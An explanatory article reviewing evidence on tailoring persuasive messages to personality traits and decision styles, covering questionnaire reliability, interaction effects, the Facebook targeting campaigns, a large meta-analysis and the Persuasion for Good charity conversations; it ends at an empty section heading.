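# Tailoring Persuasion to Personality and Decision Style: Evidence and Statistical Pitfalls

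## What tailoring to personality means and what would show that it works

Tailoring, which psychologists call personalised persuasion, means choosing an argument or its wording to fit the recipient. A charity might send the story of one child to donors it thinks are warm-hearted, and a page of results to donors it thinks are methodical. Good salespeople do something like this by intuition, and Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) traces the practice back to Aristotle. Psychologists usually start from a measured characteristic of the recipient, often a personality trait, and ask whether a message written for that trait persuades the person more than another message would have.

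For most of its history, tailoring persuasion to personality was too laborious to use on large numbers of people. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, divide the work into two steps: finding out the recipient's psychological profile and writing a message that suits it. Software could already estimate traits from Facebook likes or card spending, but people still had to write each version of the message. Language models now do that too, so tailoring takes little effort, and a chatbot can change its arguments during a conversation. Whether tailoring has any effect is a separate question, and it is easy to get wrong because several different findings look like evidence that it does.

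### The Big Five and decision style

Most of this research describes personality by the Big Five, five broad traits on which people differ. Thørrisen and Sadeghi (2023), in *The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI)*, describe them in everyday words. Extraversion means being sociable and active, agreeableness means being soft-hearted and trusting, conscientiousness means being organised and reliable, and openness means being curious and creative. Emotional stability means being calm and relaxed. Most psychologists name this trait after its opposite end, neuroticism, though some questionnaires use "negative emotionality" instead.

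Researchers found these five by looking at which descriptions of people tend to go together. The model has critics, but it is the most widely used in the field. Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003) explain in *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains* that the model is also a hierarchy. Extraversion summarises narrower facets such as sociability, which in turn covers specific habits such as being talkative. Two people can therefore have the same extraversion score for different reasons, one because they love parties and the other because they take charge of meetings, and a message written for "an extravert" may suit only one of them.

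A typical questionnaire item is a short description that people rate by how well it fits them. UC San Diego's *Big Five Inventory-2-Short Form (BFI-2-S)* reproduces a 30-item form in which respondents complete the phrase "I am someone who..." with statements such as "is outgoing, sociable", and mark their agreement from 1 to 5. Six statements cover each trait. Some describe the opposite of the trait ("tends to be quiet"), so the researcher reverses those scores, counting a 5 as a 1. A person's extraversion score is the average of the six extraversion statements.

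Decision style is a person's habitual way of deciding. UBC Sauder's *Decision Styles Scale (DSS)* describes a rational style, which means searching thoroughly for information and comparing the alternatives systematically, and an intuitive style, which means deciding quickly, mainly on hunches and feelings. UBC Sauder's *Rational and intuitive decision style scale items* lists five statements for each, such as "I thoroughly evaluate decision alternatives before making a final choice" for the rational style and "When making decisions, I rely mainly on my gut feelings" for the intuitive style. Each style has its own score, so someone who reads every review and then buys the car that felt right can score high on both. A persuader therefore can't infer from a customer's high rational score that the customer ignores feelings.

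An older 25-item questionnaire, which UBC Sauder's *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)* summarises, also measures avoidant, dependent and spontaneous styles. Decision style partly overlaps with personality. Hamilton, Shih and Mohammed (2016), in *The Development and Validation of the Rational and Intuitive Decision Styles Scale*, tested their ten items on five samples and found the pattern of correlations with the Big Five that they expected. An apparent effect of decision style might therefore be partly the effect of a correlated personality trait.

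### Scores, not types

Questionnaire results don't support dividing people into two distinct groups, introverts and extraverts. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) reviews a related idea, that pupils learn best when teaching fits their personal style. It distinguishes "type" theories, which put people into distinct groups, from dimensional theories, which give everyone a graded score. The Myers–Briggs test, still popular with employers, is based on a type theory, and the review notes that objective studies have given little support to its assumption that people cluster into groups.

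Extraversion scores tend to cluster around the average. Føllesdal and Soto tested a Norwegian translation of the full Big Five questionnaire in *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* (2022). In their second sample, of 409 people, the average extraversion score was 3.57 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.66. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the sample fell between 2.9 and 4.2. Splitting the sample at the average would therefore put many people with nearly identical scores in opposite groups. Below, "introvert" and "extravert" are shorthand for people in the lower and upper parts of a single scale.

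### Short and long questionnaires

The most thorough Big Five questionnaire, the NEO-PI-R, has 240 items and takes about 45 minutes. Few participants in a persuasion experiment would put up with that, so Gosling and colleagues built the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), which takes about a minute. Respondents rate two items per trait from 1 to 7. For extraversion, the items are "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet".

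A shorter questionnaire can be less reliable. One check is internal consistency, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the items on a scale rise and fall together. A common minimum is 0.70. The TIPI's values ranged from 0.40 for agreeableness to 0.73 for emotional stability. Gosling and colleagues expected low values because they had chosen each pair of items to cover different parts of a trait, and they gave more weight to other checks. When students retook the TIPI after six weeks, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.72 on average. The figure for the established 44-item Big Five Inventory was 0.80, but over only two weeks, which favors the longer questionnaire. Scores on the two instruments correlated at 0.77.

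Thørrisen and Sadeghi reviewed 27 versions of the TIPI in 18 languages and judged it less favourably. Retest correlations were adequate, averaging 0.74, but alpha averaged 0.53, and only the Turkish version reached an acceptable alpha on all five traits. They still consider the TIPI a reasonable compromise when survey time is scarce.

The 30-item BFI-2-S is intermediate in length. In two of the samples that Matz and colleagues recruited, its alphas ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. Its developers still recommend the full version for most studies because it is more reliable and valid (Colby College, *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*). Persuasion researchers often use shorter questionnaires anyway. In *Persuasion for Good*, a study of online conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) used 25 questions for the Big Five and only four for decision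 style. The noisy scores from such short questionnaires make a real trait effect harder to detect.

Even a long questionnaire may give a rather different picture of someone than a persuader would form by watching them. Føllesdal and Soto also asked colleagues to rate some of their participants, and the participants' self-ratings correlated with the colleagues' ratings at only 0.47 on average. Neither rating has to be wrong, since people know things about their own moods that their colleagues never see.

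### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose a researcher gives argument A to a randomly chosen half of a group and argument B to the rest, and A moves opinions two points further. Luck might have put the more persuadable people in the half that got A. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two arguments worked equally well. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A significant difference can still be too small to matter, and anyone who runs enough tests will get some significant results by luck.

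With a measure of personality in hand, the researcher can use such tests on three quite different claims.

Some people are easier to persuade than others. If agreeable people give more to charity whichever appeal they hear, agreeableness has a main effect, meaning an average difference in outcome between people high and low on the trait. A fundraiser could use that difference to decide whom to call, but not what to say.

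Some arguments work better on people in general. If stories raise more money than statistics on average, the type of appeal has a main effect, and the fundraiser should tell more stories, again without needing a personality test.

Tailoring can be justified only if the advantage of one argument over another differs between people who differ on a trait, which statisticians call an interaction. Wang and colleagues first ask how people's backgrounds relate to donating, and then which strategies raise more money from people with particular backgrounds. Only the second question tests for an interaction. Reports of this kind of research are easy to misread because "personality predicts persuasion" could describe a finding on either question.

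### Why an interaction is not enough

An interaction is necessary but not sufficient for tailoring to help. The invented figures below illustrate why by giving how many points each argument moves the average introvert and the average extravert, in a population with equal numbers of both.

| Case | Group | Argument A | Argument B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | Introverts | 10 | 6 | +4 |
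| Same winner | Extraverts | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Same winner | Everyone | 9.5 | 7 | +2.5 |
| Different winners | Introverts | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Different winners | Extraverts | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Different winners | Everyone | 8.5 | 7.5 | +1 |

In the case where the same argument wins in both groups, A beats B by four points among introverts and by one point among extraverts. The interaction is the difference between those advantages, three points, and a large enough study would find it statistically significant. But A is still the better argument for both groups, so a persuader should use it for everyone, even if they know each person's personality.

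In the case where the two groups have different best arguments, extraverts respond better to B. This pattern is called a crossover interaction. Giving each group its better argument produces an average of 9.5 points, compared with 8.5 when everyone gets A. Even here, the one-point gain is modest, because A is already the better argument for half of the population.

In practice, one message can work best for people at both ends of a trait. When Matz and colleagues had a language model write phone advertisements for people at each end of a trait, they left out neuroticism because they reasoned that an advertisement written for emotionally stable people would appeal to anxious people too.

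The choice of comparison matters just as much. Many experiments compare a matched message with a mismatched one, such as the extravert's message sent to an introvert. In the same-winner case, if a researcher labels A the introvert's argument and B the extravert's, matched recipients move by 9 points on average (10 for introverts who get A, 8 for extraverts who get B) and mismatched recipients by 7.5. Matching appears to add 1.5 points, but sending A to everyone would have moved recipients by 9.5 on average, more than matching did. With two equal groups, the difference between matched and mismatched messages always equals half the interaction, so it cannot show whether a crossover exists.

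Traits are scores, so the two groups are a simplification, and the lesson should be checked without them. Let T be a person's extraversion in standard deviations above the average, and let the table's introverts and extraverts stand for people at T = −1 and T = +1. If the advantage of A changes along a straight line, it is 2.5 − 1.5T in the same-winner case and 1 − 3T in the case with different winners. B is better where the advantage of A is negative. In the same-winner case, that is true only above T = 1.67, which is about 5% of people if extraversion follows a bell curve, and perfect tailoring would add about 0.03 points to the average. In the case with different winners, B is better above T = 0.33, which is about 37% of people, and the gain is about 0.76 points. For any interaction, it is therefore useful to know where the lines for A and B cross and how many people fall beyond that point.

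Pashler and colleagues proposed a test of this kind for learning styles that applies to persuasion almost unchanged. Researchers must classify people by the characteristic, assign them at random to the different methods, and give everyone the same final test. The results must then show a crossover. Most studies in the large literature on learning styles had not used this design. Among those that had, Pashler and colleagues found virtually no evidence of a crossover, and several studies contradicted it. They added that many versions of the idea remained untested, so one could not say that all had failed.

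### The argument for tailoring in five premises

The case for tailoring to personality can now be put as a chain of five premises, all of which have to hold.

1. The persuader can know the recipient's trait.
2. The trait changes how people respond to an argument.
3. The persuader can predict the direction of that change in advance.
4. The tailored message beats the best generic message, and not merely a mismatched one.
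5. The gain reaches what people believe or do outside a survey.

The first premise matters because misclassifying people quickly reduces the gain from tailoring. In the crossover case above, suppose the persuader misclassifies a share *e* of each group. Misclassified introverts lose four points each and misclassified extraverts lose two, so the average falls to 9.5 − 3*e*. Once the persuader misclassifies more than a third of people, tailoring does worse than using A on everyone. A self-report questionnaire may well keep errors below that threshold, but a guess from a few lines of text may not.

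Evidence for the second premise has to be an interaction. The third premise is needed because a persuader must choose a message beforehand, and an interaction discovered afterwards is little help with that choice. One could argue that anxious people respond strongly to a frightening appeal because they take threats seriously, or weakly because they look away. A researcher who waits for the data can choose whichever explanation fits, and with many traits and many strategies, some pattern will turn up by chance. Writing down the prediction before the study prevents the researcher from choosing the explanation afterwards.

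The field sounds confident about the fourth premise. Kellogg Insight, reporting on a framework by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, describes the common theme of existing research on generative AI as the finding that individualised messages do better than generic ones. However, that research mixes tailoring to personality with tailoring to demographics and to moral values, and the measured benefit of tailoring depends on how good the generic message was. In the crossover case, tailoring gains two points if the generic message is B but only one if it is A, which is the message a sensible persuader would use.

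The first experiments by Matz and colleagues show how a sound design can still leave this premise open. Participants saw two advertisements, one written for each end of a trait, and marked on an 11-point scale which was the more effective. The format has a real advantage: someone who likes all advertisements cannot distort the result, because only the preference between the two counts. But there was no generic advertisement in the pair. And if more extraverted people lean further towards the extravert's advertisement, that slope alone leaves it uncertain whether introverts preferred their own advertisement or just liked the other one by a smaller margin. (Later studies in the same paper measured effectiveness in other ways.)

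Those ratings also bear on the fifth premise, because they measure perceived persuasiveness, or how convincing a message seems to its reader. People may like a message without changing their minds or buying the phone. Similarly, in education, Pashler and colleagues found ample evidence that people have preferences about how they take in information, but almost none that teaching to those preferences helped them learn. The charity conversations that Wang and colleagues collected included a stricter measure, in which participants privately entered how much of their payment for the task they would donate.

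## Why a matched argument might persuade more, and the early tests

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a message that fits its reader should persuade more than one that doesn't. More than one may apply to the same advertisement, but they lead to different predictions about when matching will help, and one implies that matching will sometimes backfire.

### Relevance, ease and fit

The simplest explanation is that a matched argument is more relevant to the reader. An extravert who reads that a phone will keep her close to her friends gets a reason she already cares about, and the advertisement may also make her think about herself. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that people find a message that fits their lasting traits more relevant and relate it to themselves, which makes their attitudes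 or behaviour easier to change.

A matched argument might also persuade more because its familiar terms make it easier to follow. People tend to mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign that the message is true or the product is good, so fluency should help a poor argument about as much as a sound one.

A more specific theory, from the psychologist E. Tory Higgins, distinguishes a promotion focus, in which people attend mainly to what they could gain, from a prevention focus, in which they attend mainly to what they could lose. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) uses exercise to illustrate messages matched to each focus. "Exercise leads to good health" should suit someone with a promotion focus, and "not exercising leads to illness" someone with a prevention focus. Both messages recommend exercise on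 much the same evidence, but their wording fits different ways of pursuing goals. Psychologists call this match between wording and reader regulatory fit. According to Higgins, fit makes people "feel right" about what they are reading, and they carry that feeling over to the advice.

### When matching makes people think harder

Relevance also makes people think harder about a message, which a persuader may not want. This idea is central to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. Elaboration is their word for thinking through the arguments in a message. When people are both motivated and able to do this, their opinion afterwards depends mainly on how good they find the arguments. Otherwise, they rely more on cues, such as how expert the speaker seems.

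Petty and Cacioppo tested the idea with Rachel Goldman in 1981. Students heard a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Some were told it would start the following year, so they would have to sit it themselves, and others that it would start in ten years. The quality of the arguments made a large difference among students who expected to sit the exam. The others paid more attention to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a secondary-school class.

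A matched message, like the earlier date, may make people rely more on the arguments. As a simplification, suppose that a person's change of opinion is *eq* + (1 − *e*)*c*. Here *e* is the share of the person's judgement that rests on the arguments, *q* is how favourable those arguments look on reflection (negative if they mostly provoke objections), and *c* is the effect of the cues. Let *c* be 1, and let matching raise *e* from 0.3 to 0.6. Matching then changes the shift in opinion from 1.9 to 2.8 points when the arguments are strong (*q* = 4), and from 0.4 to −0.2 points when they are weak (*q* = −1). In this model, matching helps only if the arguments are more persuasive than the cues.

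Christian Wheeler, Petty and George Bizer found this pattern with personality in 2005. They wrote advertisements for a video recorder to suit either extraverts or introverts, with either strong or weak reasons to buy. Matching the advertisement to the reader's personality made it more persuasive when the reasons were strong and less persuasive when they were weak.

The model doesn't always predict that matching will backfire. People who are barely paying attention may treat the match as a cue ("this is for someone like me"), and then it helps whether the arguments are strong or weak. The model is therefore useful for explaining results but harder for a persuader to apply, because the persuader needs to know in advance how closely the recipient will read.

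### Reasons for some people, feelings for others

Cacioppo and Petty also studied need for cognition, the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking. It resembles the rational decision style but differs from it, because a person who dislikes effortful thinking may still compare six mortgages before choosing one.

The obvious prediction for both characteristics is that people who like to reason will respond to reasons, and people who decide by intuition will respond to feelings or a vivid example. Geoffrey Haddock and colleagues found something close to this in 2008. An emotional message worked better on people who seek out emotion, and a factual message on people with a high need for cognition.

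In the elaboration likelihood model, people with a high need for cognition are more sensitive to the difference between good and bad arguments, not more open to arguments in general. A flawed logical appeal should therefore persuade them less than it persuades other people. How well logical appeals work on rational deciders thus depends on the quality of the logic.

One could also argue that a persuader should do the opposite and send facts to people who go by feeling. Murray and Karen Millar reported in 1990 that attitudes based on feelings changed more in response to factual arguments, and attitudes based on beliefs changed more in response to emotional ones. One explanation is that people defend the basis of an attitude when someone attacks it directly. Leandre Fabrigar and Petty reported the reverse in 1999, with matched appeals working better. Both findings have plausible explanations,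 so a persuader cannot choose between the two approaches from theory alone.

### Noticing the tailoring

Matching may also fail because the recipient notices it. Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom to choose. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports on a research synthesis suggesting that commanding language in health campaigns provokes reactance. A message that seems to draw on too much knowledge about its reader might provoke it too.

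The evidence so far suggests that a warning alone doesn't undo the effect of matching. Matz and colleagues told some participants that a language model had written their phone advertisements for particular personalities. This did not significantly change the link between people's traits and the advertisements they preferred. However, participants filled in the personality questionnaire only after comparing the advertisements, so they had no reason to think the advertiser had profiled them personally. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested political advertisements, where people might object more to being targeted. Advertisements that matched people's openness kept an advantage over mismatched ones despite the warning.

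Recipients who don't object to personalisation may still feel stereotyped. A persuader who can't measure a trait may infer it from age, sex or nationality, and many people don't fit the pattern of their group. If a retired engineer gets a sentimental leaflet because the sender thinks old people are sentimental, he may be irritated both because the argument doesn't suit him and because he can guess why he got it. Even an accurate inference can offend if the trait is unflattering, such as when a customer learns that an insurer has classed them as anxious.

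### Early tests with ratings and beliefs

The best-known early test of matching to the Big Five is *Personalized Persuasion* (Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen, 2012). The researchers wrote five advertisements for a single phone, each addressing the motives they associated with one trait, and showed them to 324 people. Hirsh said on the radio station WAMC that the extraversion version was about keeping in touch with friends and being "wherever the excitement is", while the conscientiousness version was about being productive and achieving goals. Participants rated how much each advertisement made them want to buy the phone. They gave higher ratings to advertisements that better fitted their personality scores.

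This is fairly good evidence for premise 2, that traits change how people respond to an argument, at least for ratings. The phone was the same throughout, so extraverts could not have been choosing a more sociable product. Each person rated all five advertisements, so a general fondness for phones cannot explain the pattern. The study also gives some support to premise 3, since the researchers decided which trait each advertisement matched when they wrote it.

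The evidence is narrow, though. Each trait had only one advertisement, so another feature of the extraversion version, such as a catchier phrase, could explain part of its appeal to a particular kind of reader. People who rate an advertisement highly also may not buy the product. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), which relies on similar ratings, cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people judge a message to be and their attitudes or intentions, which means the two share only about a sixth of their variance.

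Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, studied arguments about social and political issues instead of advertising, and measured changes of belief instead of ratings. They expected emotional arguments to appeal to some personalities and factual arguments to others, and found that conscientious, open and agreeable people were more convinced by emotional arguments.

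That is easy to believe of agreeable people, whom personality questionnaires describe as soft-hearted, but harder to believe of conscientious people. A persuader who knew only that conscientious people are organised and reliable might well have sent them the facts. Perhaps they feel a duty to respond to someone's distress, but premise 3 requires a prediction, and this explanation came after the result.

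The finding would also be hard to use. If the three traits were independent, seven in eight people would score above average on at least one, so a persuader who sent emotional arguments to anyone high on any of the three would send them to almost everybody. For someone who is conscientious but disagreeable, the two traits predict different responses, and the persuader would need to know how much weight to give each.

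### The Facebook experiments

The most widely cited evidence that tailoring changes behaviour is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people, none of whom filled in a questionnaire. Instead, the researchers targeted people who had liked a page or topic that earlier data had linked to a personality trait.

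The first campaign advertised an online beauty retailer to more than three million British women. The researchers wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. According to the news report *One Facebook 'like' is all it takes to target adverts, academics find*, more than 10,000 women clicked, 390 bought something, and sales were 54% higher when the advertisement matched the audience than when it didn't. The second campaign, for a crossword app, matched advertisements to the audience's openness and had similar results.

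The 54% is a relative increase in sales, not the share of people who would otherwise have refused but were won over by the right wording. Only about one woman in 8,000 bought anything. If Facebook had shown matched and mismatched advertisements to equal numbers of women, 54% more sales would mean roughly 236 purchases against 154, a difference of about 80 among three million people. With so few purchases, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage would be wide, from about 26% to 89%. The gain might still be worthwhile to an advertiser who pays very little for each viewer.

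The third campaign was for a shooting game. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers compared an advertisement for introverts ("Phew! Hard day?") with the company's usual one ("Ready? FIRE!"). The introverts' version was 1.3 times as likely to get a click and 1.2 times as likely to lead to a purchase. This is closer to the comparison in premise 4 than the other two campaigns were, because the alternative was a generic message the company already used. But the researchers showed both versions to an introverted audience. Extraverts might also have preferred a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day, so the new version may simply have been a better advertisement for everyone.

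In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the more basic objection that people were not randomly assigned to advertisements. Random assignment makes the people who see one advertisement similar to those who see the other. The original researchers chose the audiences and the advertisements, but Facebook's software determined which members of each audience saw which advertisement. It showed each advertisement to the people it predicted were most likely to respond, and adjusted those predictions using early results. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach people of different ages or with different shopping habits, so a difference in sales may come from the viewers rather than the wording.

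In their *Reply to Eckles et al.* (2018), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues agreed that such software can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but thought it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. Their argument has some merit. If Facebook had merely found better customers for the extraverts' advertisement, that advertisement would have sold more in both audiences, which would not look like matching. To produce the appearance of matching, the software would have had to find better customers for the extraverts' advertisement among extraverts and for the introverts' advertisement among introverts.

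That could happen, however, because the software optimises delivery for each combination of advertisement and audience. If matching has a small real effect, the matched advertisement gets a few more early clicks, so the software identifies sooner what kind of person responds to it and shows it to more such people. The final difference would be larger than the wording alone could produce. The pattern is therefore some evidence that matching works, but the 54% is a poor estimate of how large its effect is.

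Rerunning the campaigns with advertising platforms' testing tools would not settle the matter. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain that these tools appear to randomise who sees each advertisement, but the targeting software still shows each one to a different mix of users, which they call divergent delivery.

### What 702 experiments found

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues made the largest attempt to combine the evidence, a meta-analysis that pools 702 randomised experiments with 206,482 participants. All the experiments tested what they call motivational matching, which means fitting a message to people's goals, needs or values, or to the motives a situation brings out. They left out the Facebook campaigns, partly because over a million observations would have outweighed all the other data, and partly because very unequal numbers of people had seen the different advertisements, which suggested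 that assignment was not random.

The average correlation between getting the matched message and responding more favourably was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22), equivalent to a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. If one person gets the matched message and another the comparison message, the first will respond more favourably about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Most ways of improving a message have a smaller effect.

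The effects vary widely around the average. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that 95% of true effects lie between −0.38 and 0.66. If those effects follow a bell curve with the spread they report, about a quarter are negative, meaning that the message researchers chose as the match did worse than the one it was compared with.

Some of this variation depends on the competitor, as one would expect from the argument about mismatched messages in the previous section.

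| What the matched message competed with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A message that conflicts with the person's motives | 0.30 |
| A mismatched message of unclear type | 0.28 |
| A message unrelated to the motive | 0.19 |
| A generic message | 0.17 |
| A message with something for each group | 0.17 |
| A message matched to fewer characteristics | 0.16 |

Matching looks almost twice as effective when compared with a message that conflicts with people's motives as when compared with a generic one. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues suggest that part of the apparent benefit of a good match may be the harm done by a bad one. If so, a persuader could get much of the benefit without a personality test, by avoiding messages that put people off. The rows come from different experiments on different topics, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. Still, matched messages persuaded more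 than generic ones on average, which supports premise 4, though this doesn't show how often the generic message was the best one available.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found no strong sign that publication bias had inflated the overall average. Journals tend to prefer positive results, but effects in published articles were not significantly larger than those in dissertations. Of 152 checks for various kinds of bias, 32 were significant, and of these, 18 pointed to inflated effects and 14 to deflated ones.

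The results for interactions, which tailoring depends on, are less reassuring. When the researchers analysed them separately from simple comparisons of two messages, a large share had p-values only just below 0.05, as one would expect if some researchers had tried several analyses until one gave a significant result, or had left disappointing interactions unpublished. Very few of the studies had registered their predictions in advance.

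The 0.20 also includes experiments that matched the message to the product (selling chocolate on its taste and granola on its nutrients) or to a frame of mind the researchers had just induced, so it is not an estimate for personality. Neither kind of matching requires knowing anything about the individual. Matching to context in these ways had an average effect of 0.22, compared with 0.17 for matching to characteristics of the person. The effect was also 0.17 when researchers measured the characteristic directly and 0.14 when they inferred it from something like nationality, but the difference between those two was not significant. Earlier meta-analyses of tailoring to demographics or health beliefs, mostly in health campaigns, generally found effects between 0.06 and 0.10. Motives therefore seem a better target than age or sex, and matching to a situation seems to work at least as well as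 matching to a person.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues give no separate figure for the Big Five, and their inclusion rules made Big Five studies less likely to qualify. They accepted only experiments that put people into categories, which excluded those that tested an interaction with a continuous trait score, the better way to analyse personality. They also required different people to see different messages, which rules out a design like that of Hirsh and colleagues. Their search ended in December 2018, so the meta-analysis contains none of the recent experiments with language models.

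There is also little evidence on lasting change. The researchers extracted more than 2,000 effects on attitudes measured on the day people saw the message, nine measured one to six months later, and none after that. They had more evidence on behaviour. In simple comparisons, the average effect was 0.18 for behaviour that researchers observed and 0.08 for behaviour that people reported themselves. The gap probably comes from differences between the two sets of studies, since it would be odd if matching changed what people do more than what they say they do. Many of the self-report studies tried to get people to stop smoking, which is harder than getting them to choose a particular shampoo.

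Support for premise 2 is strong if "trait" means any motive or value, but moderate for the Big Five, where it rests on a few studies that each have some weakness. Premise 3 is harder to judge. Researchers who used theory to choose the match were right more often than wrong, but published studies probably overstate their success rate, which likely also depends on what they were matching. It is easy to guess that an extravert will like a phone that leads to parties, because the advertisement more or less describes the trait. It is much less obvious whether the same extravert will give more to charity after a logical appeal, an emotional story or a small first request.

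## Traits, decision styles and ten strategies in the Persuasion for Good conversations

In 2019, Wang and colleagues published an early study of that kind of question using real conversations and real money. They recruited 1,285 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and collected 1,017 typed conversations. In each, one participant tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children, an international charity.

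Everyone first filled in a survey that produced 23 scores: five for the Big Five traits, two for decision style, six for moral foundations (how much weight a person gives to concerns such as preventing harm or respecting authority) and ten for personal values such as benevolence and achievement. The researchers then assigned the persuader role at random. Persuaders got tips on strategies, with example sentences, while their partners knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Each person had to take at least ten turns, and afterwards both privately entered how much they would give. Of the 1,017 partners, 545 (54%) gave something.

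In the conversations that the researchers coded in detail, 236 people agreed to donate, but 88 of them then privately entered nothing. Counting promises instead of private entries would have made the persuaders look much more successful than they were.

### The ten strategies

Four research assistants coded 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence, using a scheme with seven kinds of appeal and three kinds of question. They practised on shared examples until Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.70 for every category. Alpha is 1 when coders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

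| Strategy | Example | Sentences | Link with donating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | A donation could "help many young children" | 325 | 0.06 |
| Emotional appeal | "This should make you mad and want to help." | 237 | 0.03 |
| Credibility appeal | "the charity is highly rated" | 779 | −0.11 |
| Foot-in-the-door | "sometimes even a small help is a lot" | 134 | 0.06 |
| Self-modelling | "I will match your donation." | 150 | −0.02 |
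| Personal story | "I like to give a little money to charity each month." | 91 | 0.36 |
| Donation information | "Your donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." | 362 | 0.31* |
| Question about the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | 167 | 0.11 |
| Question about the task | "What do you think of the charity?" | 180 | −0.004 |
| Personal question | "Do you have kids?" | 151 | 0.02 |

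Some of these labels are broader than their names suggest. A foot-in-the-door is normally a small request followed by a larger one, but the example in the table contains no request. It makes a small gift seem worthwhile, which is a different technique. Emotional appeals include touching stories as well as attempts to make the listener angry or guilty.

The last column gives coefficients from a logistic regression, a statistical model of a yes-or-no outcome, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05. The analysis covers 252 people because it includes only the first conversation of anyone who took part more than once. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the multiplier for the odds, which are the chance of donating divided by the chance of not donating. For donation information, *e* to the power of 0.31 is 1.36. If someone starts with the overall 54% chance of donating,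 the odds are 1.17, and multiplying them by 1.36 gives 1.60, or a chance of about 62%.

Donation information was the only strategy with a significant main effect. Personal stories had a larger coefficient, but the coders found only 91 such sentences, so the estimate is less certain.

### Who gave

Several traits also had main effects. Wang and colleagues could estimate these from all 1,017 conversations because the analysis did not require strategy codes. Agreeableness had the largest coefficient, 0.58, so a one-unit increase would raise a 54% chance of donating to 68%. People who cared more about preventing harm (0.38) and those who valued benevolence (0.18) were also more likely to donate, as one would expect with a children's charity.

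The rational decision style also had a positive main effect (0.25). The coefficient for the intuitive style was close to zero (−0.02), although Wang and colleagues write that intuitive deciders were less likely to donate.

### When the strategy seemed to depend on the person

To learn which strategies suit which people, Wang and colleagues tested interactions between the scores and the ten strategies. They expected the strategies' effects to vary especially with the four characteristics just described: agreeableness, concern about harm, benevolence and rational style. But none of the interactions they discuss in detail involves any of these four. Emotional appeals were associated with more donations among extraverted people (0.54), and personal questions with more donations among neurotic people (0.76).

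Suppose an emotional appeal makes no difference to a person of average extraversion, who has an even chance of donating. The coefficient of 0.54 implies that the appeal would multiply the odds by 1.72 (*e*^0.54) for someone one unit more extraverted, raising the chance of a donation from 50% to 63%, and divide them by 1.72 for someone one unit less extraverted, lowering the chance to 37%. The unit is probably one point on the five-point scale, which is a large difference between two people. Taken at face value, this is the crossover that tailoring requires, because a persuader would do better to use emotional appeals on extraverts and avoid them with introverts.

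The result for personal questions is harder to use. Perhaps anxious people relax when a stranger takes an interest in them, but a negative coefficient would have been just as easy to explain, so the result doesn't support premise 3.

The coefficients for decision style are the most direct evidence on whether persuaders should match strategies to a person's style. A positive coefficient means that the strategy was associated with more donations among people who scored higher on that style.

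| Strategy | Rational style | Intuitive style |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Credibility appeal | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Foot-in-the-door | 0.41 | 0.47* |
| Self-modelling | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Personal story | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| Donation information | −0.32 | −0.02 |
| Question about the charity | 0.36 | −0.29 |
| Question about the task | 0.03 | 0.12 |
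| Personal question | 0.33 | 0.19 |

None of the four estimates for logical and emotional appeals across the rational and intuitive styles is significant, so they neither support nor refute the prediction that logical appeals suit rational deciders and emotional appeals suit intuitive ones. The coefficient for logical appeals and the rational style is slightly negative, and emotional appeals have a larger coefficient for the rational style than for the intuitive one.

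The only significant result is for foot-in-the-door and the intuitive style, which Wang and colleagues mark in their table but don't discuss. The coefficient for the rational style is almost as large (0.41). People who decide quickly could be agreeing to a small request before thinking about where it leads, but that wouldn't explain the rational coefficient. If both estimates are right, a persuader should use the technique on anyone who scores high on either scale, so the results give little guidance on matching it to a decision style.

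Wang and colleagues "caution against overinterpreting these interaction effects" until someone has coded the remaining conversations. Their caution is justified because the sample was small and there were many combinations of traits and strategies. They still treated the interactions as a basis for designing a personalised chatbot. In their conclusion, they suggest asking people high in openness questions about the charity, although their table does not mark that interaction (1.40) as significant.

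### Persuaders respond to the people they are persuading

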